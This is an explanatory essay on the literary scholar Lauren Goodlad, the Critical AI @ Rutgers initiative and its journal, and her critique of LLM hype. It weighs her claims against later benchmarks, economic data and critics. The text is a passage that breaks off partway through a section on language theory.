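# Lauren Goodlad and Critical AI: a literary scholar's case against large language model hype, AGI and existential-risk narratives

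## How the Critical AI project began, 2021 to 2023

Lauren M. E. Goodlad is a literary scholar who teaches English and comparative literature at Rutgers University in New Jersey. She also chairs the Critical AI @ Rutgers initiative and edits the journal *Critical AI*. For most of her career she wrote about Victorian fiction. Since about 2021 she has argued that "AI" is largely a marketing name for statistical models that consume a great deal of data, energy and labour, that these models do not use language as people do, and that the public should help decide what they are for. She mainly criticises large language models (LLMs), which are statistical models that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and the chatbots companies build on them.

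Goodlad often writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and existential risk, and she regards much of the talk about both as hype, meaning claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and benefit those who sell it. Definitions of AGI vary, but it generally means a hypothetical AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Existential risk, in this debate, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

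Goodlad earned her first degree, in industrial and labor relations, at Cornell, then a master's in English at New York University and a doctorate at Columbia. She taught at the University of Illinois until 2017. Her Rutgers University staff profile, *Lauren M.E. Goodlad*, lists two monographs, *Victorian Literature and the Victorian State* (2003) and *The Victorian Geopolitical Aesthetic* (2015), and edited books on goth subculture and the television series *Mad Men*. It also describes a project on Victorian genres and their afterlives, in which she places the advent of data-driven AI in late-Victorian detective fiction, including Sherlock Holmes.

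### Why a Victorianist

An interviewer for the University of California Press asked Goodlad why a scholar of Victorian literature was studying AI. She first answered "Why not?" and then, in *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (2026), listed many nineteenth-century precedents. Researchers began to model human characteristics statistically, a practice called anthropometrics, and eugenicists used such measurements to rank intelligence. Landowners enclosed the commons. Factory owners exploited their workers, who gradually formed trade unions. Speculators inflated financial bubbles, which Dickens and Trollope used in their plots, and monopolies controlled railroads, oil and steel until legislators curbed them. Goodlad sees counterparts to all this today. Companies scrape the open web for training data, mostly without consent or payment. Data workers, many of them badly treated and in poorer countries,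 label data and correct models. Investors have put large sums into what she considers a trillion-dollar bubble, and a few firms hold most of the power.

The parallels vary in strength, and the statistical one comes closest to a real line of descent. *Critical AI*, Raley and Rhee's 2023 introduction to an issue of the journal *American Literature*, points to work by the media theorist Wendy Chun on the historical ties between correlation and eugenics. But a method's origin does not settle whether it works, and epidemiologists rely on correlation too. The bubble is even weaker evidence against the technology itself, since Britain's railway mania of the 1840s ruined many investors but still left the country with railways.

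The comparison with the nineteenth century is most useful to Goodlad when she discusses monopoly and factory labour. She is arguing against technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. People in the nineteenth century organised and legislated, and the outcome changed. In her slides for a library webinar (Goodlad 2023, in *Critical AI Literacy*), she calls AI "a political economy that concentrates power" as well as a technology.

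### From a conversation in Canberra to a public programme

The idea for Critical AI can fairly be dated to 2018, and the public project to 2021. A news item carried by NJ ACTS, a New Jersey medical research alliance, dates the initiative's formation to 2018, while the initiative's own page, Critical AI @ Rutgers' *About Us*, gives no year. The fullest account is a grant application that Goodlad wrote around the end of 2020 to the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US federal funder, later published as NEH's *Unboxing Artificial Intelligence*. In 2018 Goodlad spoke at a conference at the Australian National University in Canberra and used the trip to explore common interests with Katherine Bode, a literary scholar there who works with digitised archives. In January 2020 both attended the Modern Language Association's convention, where both thought some speakers on an AI panel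 made misleading claims about human-level AI. By the time of the application, Rutgers had a working group with a steering committee. Its public events began on 12 February 2021 with a lecture on AI and social control by Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute.

The steering committee included the computer scientists Matthew Stone and David Pennock, the philosophers Elisabeth Camp and Alex Guerrero, a neuroscientist, an urban planner, a medical anthropologist and a historian of technology. In the application, Goodlad complained that "interdisciplinary" AI research usually meant a team of technologists with one token philosopher or critic attached. She wanted humanities scholars to help set the questions. She later called this "humanities in the loop", a phrase that covers the public as well as professors.

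Goodlad also wrote in the application that existing AI excelled at narrow tasks and did not advance AGI "in any appreciable form". A column in the association's journal had repeated a start-up founder's forecast that AI would be writing better screenplays than people within five years. She answered that GPT-3, OpenAI's model and the strongest text generator of the day, was "nowhere near" that. She was describing the systems of 2020, and parts of her description do not fit later models.

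With money from NEH and Rutgers, Goodlad, Bode and the ANU artist Baden Pailthorpe ran two series of online workshops in 2021 and 2022. Critical AI @ Rutgers lists the programme in *Academic Year 2021-22 Events*. Participants read a paper or a few chapters in advance, two people from different fields led the discussion, and afterwards the organisers posted a video and someone wrote a blog response. At the opening session on 7 October 2021, Bode and Stone led a discussion of a paper on LLMs published that March.

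### How an LLM is made

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that token a little more likely. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the text reads "the nurse checked his pulse" and the model gave "pulse" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6, and an adjustment that raises the probability to 0.5 lowers the penalty to about 0.7. Over billions or trillions of tokens, the model picks up spelling, grammar, facts, styles of argument and much else, because all of these help it predict the next token.

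Large language models grew quickly in the years when the Rutgers group was forming. Raley and Rhee recount that Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, in 2017. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

After this process alone, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, and it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers written by people. Then people choose the better of two answers, over many pairs, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 2 points higher, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. Finally, the developers adjust the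 LLM so that its answers score higher, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Goodlad emphasises the role of people in this process. In the University of California Press interview, she says that companies use armies of data workers to make the models "look smarter than they are". Chatbots do owe much of their polish to these workers, but the inference that the models are less capable than they look is shakier. Tuning brings out and steers abilities that a model mostly acquired earlier, and developers now also train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers instead of a human rater. The same interview describes the models as nearly memorising their training data, which is an overstatement. They can reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that recur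 often, but cannot hold all of the data.

### "Stochastic Parrots"

The workshops opened with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", by the linguist Emily M. Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. A course page headed *Stochastic Parrots* divides the paper into five parts for students: environmental cost, unfathomable training data, "down the garden path", stochastic parrots, and paths forward.

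Bender and Gebru first object that ever larger models need more energy, and that the people who suffer first from a warming climate are seldom the ones who benefit from a better model of English. They then argue that text scraped from the web is not a fair sample of humanity, because some groups write far more of it than others. GPT-2's builders, for instance, collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Reddit's American users were mostly young and male. Crude filters skew the sample further, since dropping every page with a listed sexual word also removes pages on which gay and transgender people write about their own lives. Bender and Gebru also argue that nobody can be held accountable for a collection too large to document.

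"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that other researchers went down a "garden path" by mistaking rising scores on language tests for progress towards understanding. It calls an LLM a "stochastic parrot" because the model strings together linguistic forms according to how they combined in the training text, with no reference to meaning. The model has no communicative intent, and readers find its output coherent because people cannot help reading fluent text as though someone meant it. According to the paper, such text is dangerous because anyone can produce persuasive material in bulk, with no speaker who means it. The paper proposes spending effort on choosing and documenting data, and consulting the people a system might harm before building it.

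The paper became famous partly because of a dispute at Google, where Gebru worked. Managers there objected to it before publication, and Gebru left in December 2020. Gebru called the departure a firing, while Google called it a resignation. In 2021 Gebru used foundation money to start the Distributed AI Research Institute as an alternative to corporate research, according to *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape*, a survey of humanities projects on AI (Leonard, 2024). Literary scholars also took up the paper quickly. In October 2021 DARIAH, a European network for digital humanities, advertised a roundtable at which two of the paper's authors would discuss it with three scholars from that field.

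"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gave Goodlad a link between computer science and literary criticism. In it, computer scientists and a linguist made an argument about meaning, intention and reading that literary critics could recognise, and her later theory of language relies on it. The paper's criticisms of how LLMs are built are separate from its claim that they don't understand language. Its points about energy, skewed data and missing documentation would hold even if LLMs turned out to understand a great deal, and a perfectly documented model might still understand nothing. Later arguments for and against the "parrots" view often treat the two as a single claim.

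Bender returned in March 2022 to present a second paper, written with Deborah Raji and others, about tests claimed to measure general ability. They argued that no finite set of tasks can stand for everything. *AI off the Rails* (Martin 2022) is one of the blog responses that the workshops produced. Its author, Meredith Martin, directs Princeton's digital humanities centre, which reposted it. The organisers also read opponents' work, and one session discussed "Reward Is Enough", in which researchers led by DeepMind's David Silver argued that learning from reward could by itself lead to general intelligence.

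### The journal and "Data Worlds"

Goodlad and Colin Jager, who directed the Center for Cultural Analysis at Rutgers, were already planning a journal with Duke University Press when she wrote the NEH application. The first issue of *Critical AI* appeared in the autumn of 2023 as a double issue, and the journal now comes out twice a year. The publisher's page lists 29 associate editors, each with a field: Bender for computational linguistics, Stone for natural language processing, Arvind Narayanan for privacy and fairness in computing, and others for law, philosophy, anthropology and the arts. The editors cover a very wide range of disciplines but a narrower range of opinion, since many of the technologists among them are known as critics of the industry. Contributors must write so that people outside their discipline can follow, keep specialist terms to a minimum and define the ones they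 need. They should discuss specific technologies in specific uses, and may put "AI" in quotation marks when they mean the popular notion. The journal does not accept work that an LLM has substantially written.

Bode and Goodlad edited the first issue, "Data Worlds". According to Rutgers University's announcement, it included their introduction, an essay by Christopher Newfield calling for "epistemic equality", a manifesto by the artist Sam Lavigne on scraping the web as an art practice, an interview with the design theorist Sasha Costanza-Chock, and several review essays. The issue also included *Thick Description for Critical AI*, a research article by Schuster and Schuster on start-up culture and financial technology. Newfield, Lavigne, Costanza-Chock and Caroline Schuster had all taken part in the workshops, so the issue was in good part a product of the workshops.

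It mainly criticises what Bode and Goodlad call data positivism, the belief that more data brings more certain knowledge, whatever was lost in collecting it. Bode has used such methods, including machine learning to find more than 20,000 literary works in digitised Australian newspapers. Anyone who does that kind of work soon learns that the archive depends on which papers somebody kept and which of those somebody paid to scan.

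In an invented example, a woman phones her brother to ask who will look after their father at the weekend. After a long pause he says, "Fine. I'll do it." A company that records calls adds the exchange to a dataset without either sibling's agreement. The row contains a call number, a time, "speaker B", the words, and the label "willing agreement", which a worker has a few seconds to choose from a short menu. The row omits the pause, the tone, the fact that the brother had also done the last three weekends, and the fact that his sister heard the reproach and rang back to apologise.

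Suppose 60% of such replies are really willing, but the labels put the figure at 80% because they lack information about tone and history. With 100 rows, an analyst would report 80%, plus or minus 8 points. With a million rows, the margin would shrink to less than a tenth of a point, and the analyst would be almost certain of a figure that is 20 points too high.

Statisticians have long taught that a bigger sample reduces random error but not bias, so few of them would admit to data positivism in this bare form. It is easier to find as a habit of institutions that buy and sell data. The argument is also limited when applied to LLMs, because other text can supply some of what a row of data leaves out. A model given the siblings' messages from the previous month may well classify "Fine" as grudging. But other text can't restore what nobody recorded, and it can't restore consent.

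Leonard raises a difficulty for the whole field of critical AI studies, which examines AI through its history, politics, labour and culture as well as its engineering. Its scholars stake their credibility on the claim that the models are less revolutionary than promoters say, yet they depend on public excitement about AI for interest and funding. Leonard advises using terms such as "transformer-based language models" instead of "AI", which is close to the journal's own rule. Leonard also complains that many such projects leave little trace online, though the Rutgers group mostly avoids this by publishing videos and blog posts. Funding has also proved vulnerable to government cuts. In April 2025, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, DOGE, cancelled an NEH grant that supported Goodlad's work, according to *Lauren Goodlad*, a profile from UCHRI, a University of California humanities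 institute.

### What she grants

Goodlad accepts some uses of machine learning. In the University of California Press interview, she says good can come of "powerful pattern-finding in high-quality datasets" when the task is specific and domain experts help curate the data. Her examples are interpreting data in radiology and climate research, and developing new drugs faster. The 2020 NEH application had already called narrow AI "impressively adept" at detecting some cancers, translating text and playing Go. She objects mainly to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other media from patterns in their training data, and to the push to install it in workplaces and classrooms before anyone has shown that it helps.

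Translation is the awkward item on that early list because Goodlad's concession depends on distinguishing careful specialised tools from indiscriminate general ones. Google's researchers first tested the transformer on translation, as a specialised task with its own data, but general-purpose LLMs built on the same design now translate well without a dataset curated for the purpose. The distinction was fairly clear in 2020 and has since become harder to draw.

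## The case against chatbot hype, 2023 to 2024, and how it has held up

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Goodlad's students could now use a general-purpose language model in a browser. Over the next two years she published three pieces criticizing the hype that followed, one with a fellow literary scholar, one alone and one with a computer scientist.

### The toddler and the kangaroo

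Goodlad and the literary scholar Samuel Baker open *Now the Humanities Can Disrupt "AI"* (2023), an essay for the online magazine Public Books, by comparing a toddler with statistical models. The toddler needs only a few examples to tell a kangaroo from an elephant, and knows that a kangaroo printed on a sippy cup is a picture and the cup is for drinking. Statistical models, they write, need thousands of pictures of each object, from many angles and against many backgrounds, to reach even modest skill. Unlike a model, a child has a brain that evolved over 500 million years and learns among people who talk to it. Goodlad and Baker conclude that machine "intelligence" has little in common with human thought, and they blame the comparison mainly on marketing, obscure technical talk and public ignorance.

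A language model does train on far more words than a young child hears. In the University of California Press interview, Goodlad puts a model's training data at about 20,000 years of reading for one person. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, that is nearly 900 billion words. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 22 million by the age of three, so the model gets roughly 40,000 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap because it leaves out what the child learns from sight and touch and the useful brain structure the child inherits, but no plausible correction for these would close it.

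Its implications are less clear. The amount of data a system needs to learn a skill is a poor guide to how well it will perform that skill. A trained model can also learn a new category from a few examples in a prompt, which is why OpenAI's researchers called their 2020 paper on GPT-3 "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners". The essay also conflates two kinds of system, since ChatGPT could not take images in early 2023.

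Models can now accept images, but vision is still where they compare worst with a small child. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. Goodlad and Baker's example therefore identifies a real weakness, although a current model will seldom mistake a cup for a kangaroo.

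They wanted humanities scholars to have a say in discussions where entrepreneurs were already making their pitches, and did not want teachers to "kill ChatGPT". Goodlad made a similar argument to librarians that July. In her slides, she called what the models do "probabilistic mimicry" and told the audience not to picture a film robot. She also predicted that people would find good reasons to use some chatbots for tasks they excel at, but said college writing was not one of them.

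### Who is in the loop

Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person checks or corrects an automated system. Goodlad adapted the phrase for "Humanities in the Loop" (2023), her editor's introduction to the first issue of *Critical AI*. That person usually gets involved after somebody else has decided what the system is for, and Goodlad wants people involved earlier. She restated the point in 2026, writing that researchers, teachers, students and the public "need to actively participate in the forging of their own futures".

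If a hospital were considering a chatbot to answer patients' messages, the engineers' model would have nurses correct its bad answers. Goodlad's would also have nurses and patients help decide whether to buy it, what counts as a good answer and when to switch it off. The slogan doesn't settle whose view would prevail if the patients wanted the chatbot and the nurses didn't, and neither does Duke University Press's description of the journal's aim as research and evaluation "in dialogue with" communities and the public.

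AI systems already rely on human data workers. *Teaching Critical AI Literacies* (2023), a Critical AI @ Rutgers guide that Goodlad first drafted with Sharon Stoerger and that many people have since extended, puts their number in the millions. Some of these workers read descriptions of violence and abuse so that a filter can learn to block such text. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that workers in Kenya did this for OpenAI's systems for less than two dollars an hour. Companies can auction such work across borders, which pushes wages down.

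Goodlad's complaint about how companies treat these workers is stronger than her claim that the workers make the models look smarter, and it doesn't depend on that claim. Someone who reads abuse all day for two dollars an hour has the same grievance however capable the resulting model is. The workforce has also become more mixed, since developers now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers well to write and grade specialist answers. "Exploited" is still a fair description of a great deal of data work, but not all of it.

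### "Beyond Chatbot-K"

Matthew Stone, the Rutgers computer scientist from the original steering committee, joined Goodlad to edit a two-part special issue of *Critical AI* on LLMs, which came out in April and October 2024. They introduced it with "Beyond Chatbot-K". In one contribution, *Harriet Tubman's Deep Voice*, Wallace and Peeler start from a genealogy website's 2021 feature that animated old photographs so that dead relatives appeared to blink, smile and turn their heads. In another, Mel Hogan writes about AI's environmental damage.

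Stone, Goodlad and the engineer Mark Sammons contributed a history of chatbots. As Critical AI @ Rutgers summarises it, the technology behind GPT grew out of "probabilistic scorers" for transcription and translation. A transcription program may be unable to tell from the sound alone whether a speaker said "ice cream" or "I scream". A language model scores how probable each phrase is, and the program picks the more likely one. The recording still limits what the program can write, whereas a chatbot uses the same kind of probability to produce new text without a recording to constrain it.

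The three also criticise OpenAI for building chatbots that call themselves "I". In the 1960s ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, showed how readily people credit a machine with understanding, a tendency researchers named the ELIZA effect. The three say that good practice for decades afterwards was to avoid encouraging this tendency, and that companies now make money from it. This history is a bit too neat, because Apple's Siri was saying "I" and telling jokes in 2011, four years before OpenAI existed. But they are right that nobody had to design chatbots this way, which is the useful part of their argument.

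The "K" in the title stands for whatever number comes next. Goodlad explains that technology companies "mythologize version numbers to create an aura of inexorable progress". Companies choose release dates and names partly for commercial reasons, but sequential numbers make the releases look like equal advances, and a school that waits seems to be falling behind. Goodlad and Stone expected GPT-5 soon after the special issue. It arrived in August 2025, and Goodlad calls it one of OpenAI's least impressive launches.

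Goodlad is right that model version numbers carry almost no information, so an unimpressive launch of a model with a big new number is weak evidence that progress has slowed. Comparing successive models on the same task avoids relying on the marketing.

Goodlad and Stone also coined the phrase "myth of frictionless knowing". In a later essay, *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language*, Goodlad connects it with data positivism. People count more output in less time as a gain in knowledge, she argues, and forget that thinking and learning take activity. For example, a student who asks a chatbot why Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846 might get a clear paragraph about Robert Peel, the free-trade campaign and the Irish famine. Every statement in it may be true, but if she had read two historians who disagreed about how much the famine mattered, she would have learned of their disagreement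 and had to take a side.

The chatbot may also be wrong without any sign of it. In a *Columbia Journalism Review* test from March 2025, which the Rutgers guide cites, ChatGPT misidentified 134 news articles in 200 responses. It signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. The test is old for this field, but greater accuracy would not help the student in the example, because her paragraph was already accurate.

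A lot of friction teaches nothing. Search engines also remove friction, and the Rutgers guide recommends them. A historian who can't read Portuguese gains nothing from being unable to follow a Portuguese source. Goodlad and Stone are right that people confuse having an answer with knowing something, but teachers still need a way to tell useful obstacles from useless ones.

### Energy, water, copying and bias

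In her later essay, Goodlad also lists harms of generative AI, including its energy and water use, copying without consent, and the amplification of stereotypes. She refers readers to her work with Stone for a longer account.

On energy, the Rutgers guide cites an estimate that a ChatGPT query uses about ten times as much as a web search, and a finding that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023. The ratio is less useful because it goes out of date as chips and models change, and it leaves out agents that work for hours on one request. The 4.4% figure is more reliable but covers everything in data centres, including video and banking. Greenpeace, also cited in the guide, estimated that specialised AI hardware used 14% of data centres' energy in 2023 and forecast 47% by 2030. If the 14% held in the United States, AI used about 0.6% of the country's electricity in 2023. That share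 was modest but growing very quickly, so Goodlad has a better case about the growth of AI's electricity use than about its size. Water use is harder to generalise about, since a data centre that matters little to a wet region can strain a dry one.

Copying without consent is the best established of Goodlad's complaints, because the companies hardly dispute that they did it, though they deny that it was unlawful. In 2025 a US judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its downloading of pirated copies was not, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. A legal win on training would not answer Goodlad's objection that nobody asked, credited or paid the writers.

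Bias can survive efforts to remove it. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, whom the guide cites, gave models matched texts in African American English and standard American English and asked what the speakers were like. The models attributed strikingly negative traits to the speakers of African American English, and these included models that gave positive answers when asked about African Americans directly. A check for openly offensive answers can therefore miss the problem. The result dates from 2024 and doesn't show how newer models behave, but a serious test of them would have to look for this less overt bias too.

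### Can the models replace workers?

In August 2026, when the University of California Press interviewer remarked that AI was evolving incredibly quickly, Goodlad replied that powerful companies were doing their best to create that perception. She said there was "hardly a sentence in the entire 2024 special issue" that she would not stand behind. She added that running the models often costs considerably more than employing the workers they are supposed to replace but "rarely can replace no matter how large the budget for automation".

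*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a fairly direct test of that last claim. The benchmark measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

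The change matters for her argument about cost, as an example with invented prices shows. A freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $50, and checking the result costs $150. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer. With a success rate of 2.5%, the average bill is $200 + 0.975 × $1,000, or $1,175, so trying the agent first wastes money. At 21% the bill is $990 and the client roughly breaks even, while at 41.3% the bill falls to $787.

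By that measure, Goodlad would have been right in 2025 but wrong about many projects by November 2026. She could fairly reply that a job involves more than completing projects. A freelance brief sets the goal in advance, while an employee often has to work out what the goal should be, remember what went wrong last time and answer for the result. The best agent also still fails on most of the projects, but "rarely" is too strong a word for self-contained work.

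The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are harder to reconcile with the phrase "probabilistic mimicry". In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to many hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof introduced a completely new construction. In November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, when many researchers had expected 2. Andreas Maier described the result that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*. A system that only imitated what mathematicians had written would be unlikely to find and prove an answer that many of them did not expect.

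Goodlad describes "reasoning" models as systems that slow down statistical inference to compare possible outputs. That is partly right, and it helps explain the proofs. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Developers also train these models to work through long chains of steps, so that each attempt is better. Every additional attempt adds to the cost, as she says, but it also raises the chance of finding a correct solution.

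The method depends on being able to check the output. A program can check a formal proof and test much computer code, but it cannot certify that an essay on *Bleak House* is original, so someone still has to read every draft. Goodlad's scepticism holds up better for writing, where she is an expert, than as a general statement about what LLMs can do. She partly concedes this in the same interview, acknowledging that Anthropic's coding tool has changed the outlook for software developers.

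### Is there a bubble?

Goodlad's essay on active language repeats an estimate that the AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com bubble and four times that of the subprime mortgage crisis. Multiples like these depend on what the analyst counts as wasted capital, so they mean little without an explanation of the method.

The Bank of England gives the worry a firmer basis. Reuters (November 2026), in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips, so the same money makes both firms look healthier. The Bank also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended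 on AI delivering the profits investors expect. This warning about fragility is milder than Goodlad's verdict but consistent with it.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not changed even though the models had improved a great deal. Perhaps firms reorganise slowly, or perhaps competition passes the savings on to customers, in which case a tool could be very useful without raising profits. The survey is therefore bad news for investors but much weaker evidence about usefulness. The 2025 version of the Rutgers guide went further and claimed there was no evidence that generative AI improved workers' productivity. That was already wrong, because in 2023 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 14% more problems an hour.

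### Objections from other critics of AI

Some of the sharpest criticism of this kind of writing comes from people who share its politics. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, complain that humanities scholars judge whole systems by single outputs. A critic types a prompt, gets an absurd result and treats it as a verdict on generative AI. They call this "humanities red teaming", after the security practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Their favourite example is the extra fingers that image generators used to put on human hands. Critics based arguments on this flaw, and those arguments no longer held once developers fixed it.

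Their reasoning is statistical. An LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one output is a sample of one. More attempts give a model a better chance of producing a correct proof, and they also give a critic a better chance of finding a failure. If a model fails on 2% of prompts, someone who tries 50 has about a 64% chance of finding at least one failure, and readers will see only that one.

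Offert and Dhaliwal criticise the whole field, including themselves. They don't name Goodlad, though they cite Hogan's essay from the special issue she edited with Stone. Their criticism does apply to her circle. The Rutgers guide makes much of Google's AI Overview calling Barack Obama a Muslim president in 2024, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from that. But the guide also cites tests with hundreds of queries, and Goodlad's complaints about labour, copying and monopoly don't rest on outputs. One case can also be enough when the harm is grave. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, the family has a complaint whatever the failure rate, though a critic still needs that rate to say how often it happens or whether the next model is safer.

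In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who also wrote the book *Why We Fear AI*, object to the word "hype" itself. They say that calling something hype is a technical claim that a tool can't do what its sellers promise. They agree that such false promises are everywhere and worth correcting, but doubt that correcting them addresses the main dangers, because people can use AI to flood politics with propaganda even if it is unreliable, and its errors can themselves aid repression. When the US government uses AI to search for visa holders whose speech it dislikes, mistaken matches make people keep quiet for fear that anyone could be next.

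Blix and Glimmer's argument about wages bears most directly on Goodlad. They write that sellers of AI advertise to investors and employers, and workers hear a threat. Employers can profit from that threat without replacing anyone, because workers who might be replaceable are in a weaker position to ask for a rise. The substitute also doesn't have to be as good as what it replaces. Cheap furniture that barely survives a house move has still taken much of the market from better furniture. On this view, it could be true that "the models rarely can replace workers" without that protecting anyone's pay.

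Blix and Glimmer name Emily Bender and Alex Hanna as critics who use the hype frame, but do not mention Goodlad. She has a good answer to part of the charge, since she has written about concentrated power from the start and warns of an economy that pushes professional and creative work into AI-run gigs. She could also say that a threat works only on people who believe it, so a union that knows an agent fails on most projects can dismiss the employer's threat. That argument was stronger when the best agent completed 2.5% of projects than it is at 41.3%, and a union that had relied on the models being bad at the job would now need a different one.

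## Language as action, and what it means for teaching, 2025 to 2026

When Goodlad calls chatbots mimics, she relies on a view of what language is that she set out in two pieces written mainly for other literary critics. The first, "Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language," belongs to an online series that grew out of a University of California conference in May 2024, as Jaimey Fisher explains in the series' opening essay, *Introduction*. A related article followed in the journal *Representations* in 2026, alongside several responses.

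### From langue to parole

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose lectures were published in 1916, divided a sign into a signifier, the sound or written mark, and a signified, the concept. He also separated *langue*, the system of signs that speakers of a language share, from *parole*, what people say on particular occasions. In *langue*, a word's value depends on the other words in the system. English speakers have "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat, while French speakers use *mouton* for both, so "sheep" and *mouton* have different values even when they refer to the same animal.

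Saussure made langue the main object of linguistics, and Goodlad argues that literary critics followed him too far. In the 1980s, she writes, American deconstructionists treated each literary text as a langue. The New Critics, an older school, had already taught them to study the words on the page apart from their author. She thinks critics have had surprisingly little to say about writing ever since, although most of them teach it.

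She finds a remedy among the theorists those critics had read. The Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin objected that Saussure had cut language off from dialogue. Jacques Derrida argued in a 1971 lecture that communication depends on people who wish to say something meaningful. Goodlad likes his phrase *vouloir-dire*, literally "the desire to say". She connects it to the philosopher J. L. Austin's work on how people do things with words. She also draws on the psychologist Herbert Clark, who built on Austin and treated language as something people do so that others will recognise what they mean. In the University of California Press interview, she says critics have "always been action theorists" without noticing, or they would not work so hard on their students' writing process.

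Derrida supports Goodlad's argument only in part. In the same lecture, he argued that a written mark must be able to work even when its writer is absent or dead and nobody can recover the intention behind it. A shopping list that falls out of a library book, for example, still reads as a shopping list. Derrida kept a place for intention but denied that it controls what a text means. That part of his argument fits chatbot output rather well, since people read and use it although nobody meant it. Goodlad acknowledges the gap he saw between the wish to say something and the mark on the page, but she gives the wish a bigger role than he did.

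### "It's cold in here"

In an invented example, Ana says "It's cold in here" to Ben, who is sitting beside an open window. Austin would say that she utters a meaningful sentence, makes a request by uttering it and, if Ben gets up, has an effect on him. She picks those words because she is cold, thinks Ben can reach the window and finds a hint more polite than an order. If he only agrees that it's freezing, she will see that the hint failed and ask him directly to close the window.

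A text model has only the four words and any text that comes with them. In its training data, people often answer that sentence by offering to shut a window or turn up the heating, so the model may well reply "Shall I close the window?", which would be right about Ana. But it can't feel the draught or see Ben, and the same words might come from someone viewing a flat or joking about two colleagues who aren't speaking. If a user describes the scene, a current model will usually interpret the words correctly. If the model itself produces the sentence, no one is cold or wants the window shut.

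Goodlad's argument tends to conflate two things the model lacks. Without access to the draught, the model is limited in what it can get right. Its lack of a wish concerns meaning and need not limit its performance at all.

### Why Harris and not Saussure

Goodlad thinks LLMs are closer to the "distributional hypothesis" of Zelig Harris, the American linguist who taught Noam Chomsky, than to langue. Harris proposed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Suppose that in some texts "tea" occurs near "drink", "cup" and "engine" 40, 30 and 1 times. For "coffee" the counts are 50, 35 and 1, and for "petrol" they are 1, 0 and 40. Each set of counts gives the coordinates of an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine is more than 0.99 for tea and coffee, and 0.04 for tea and petrol. A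 program can calculate this from the counts alone, without any information about what a drink is. LLMs learn much more elaborate patterns over whole passages, but from the same kind of evidence.

Goodlad, building on work by Rafael Alvarado, warns critics against treating an LLM as langue made real. Langue is an idealisation of a whole language, which nobody can collect, whereas an LLM is a statistical product that a company makes from a particular set of texts and then pays people to adjust.

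The warning is aimed at *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, a 2024 essay by Seth Perlow in the journal *PMLA*. Perlow endorses the literary scholar Ted Underwood's argument that LLMs provide empirical proof of an old poststructuralist thesis, that language is a system that shapes what people can think and not just a tool for expressing thoughts they already have. Goodlad is right that one company's model is poor evidence about a whole language. But her comparison with Harris weakens her case somewhat. If, as Harris held, the contexts in which words appear track their meanings, then a model that learns those contexts also learns something about the meanings.

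### Does training on signifiers rule out understanding?

In the University of California Press interview, Goodlad says that LLMs "train on the signifiers of language but not the signs", and so do not understand language as a person does.

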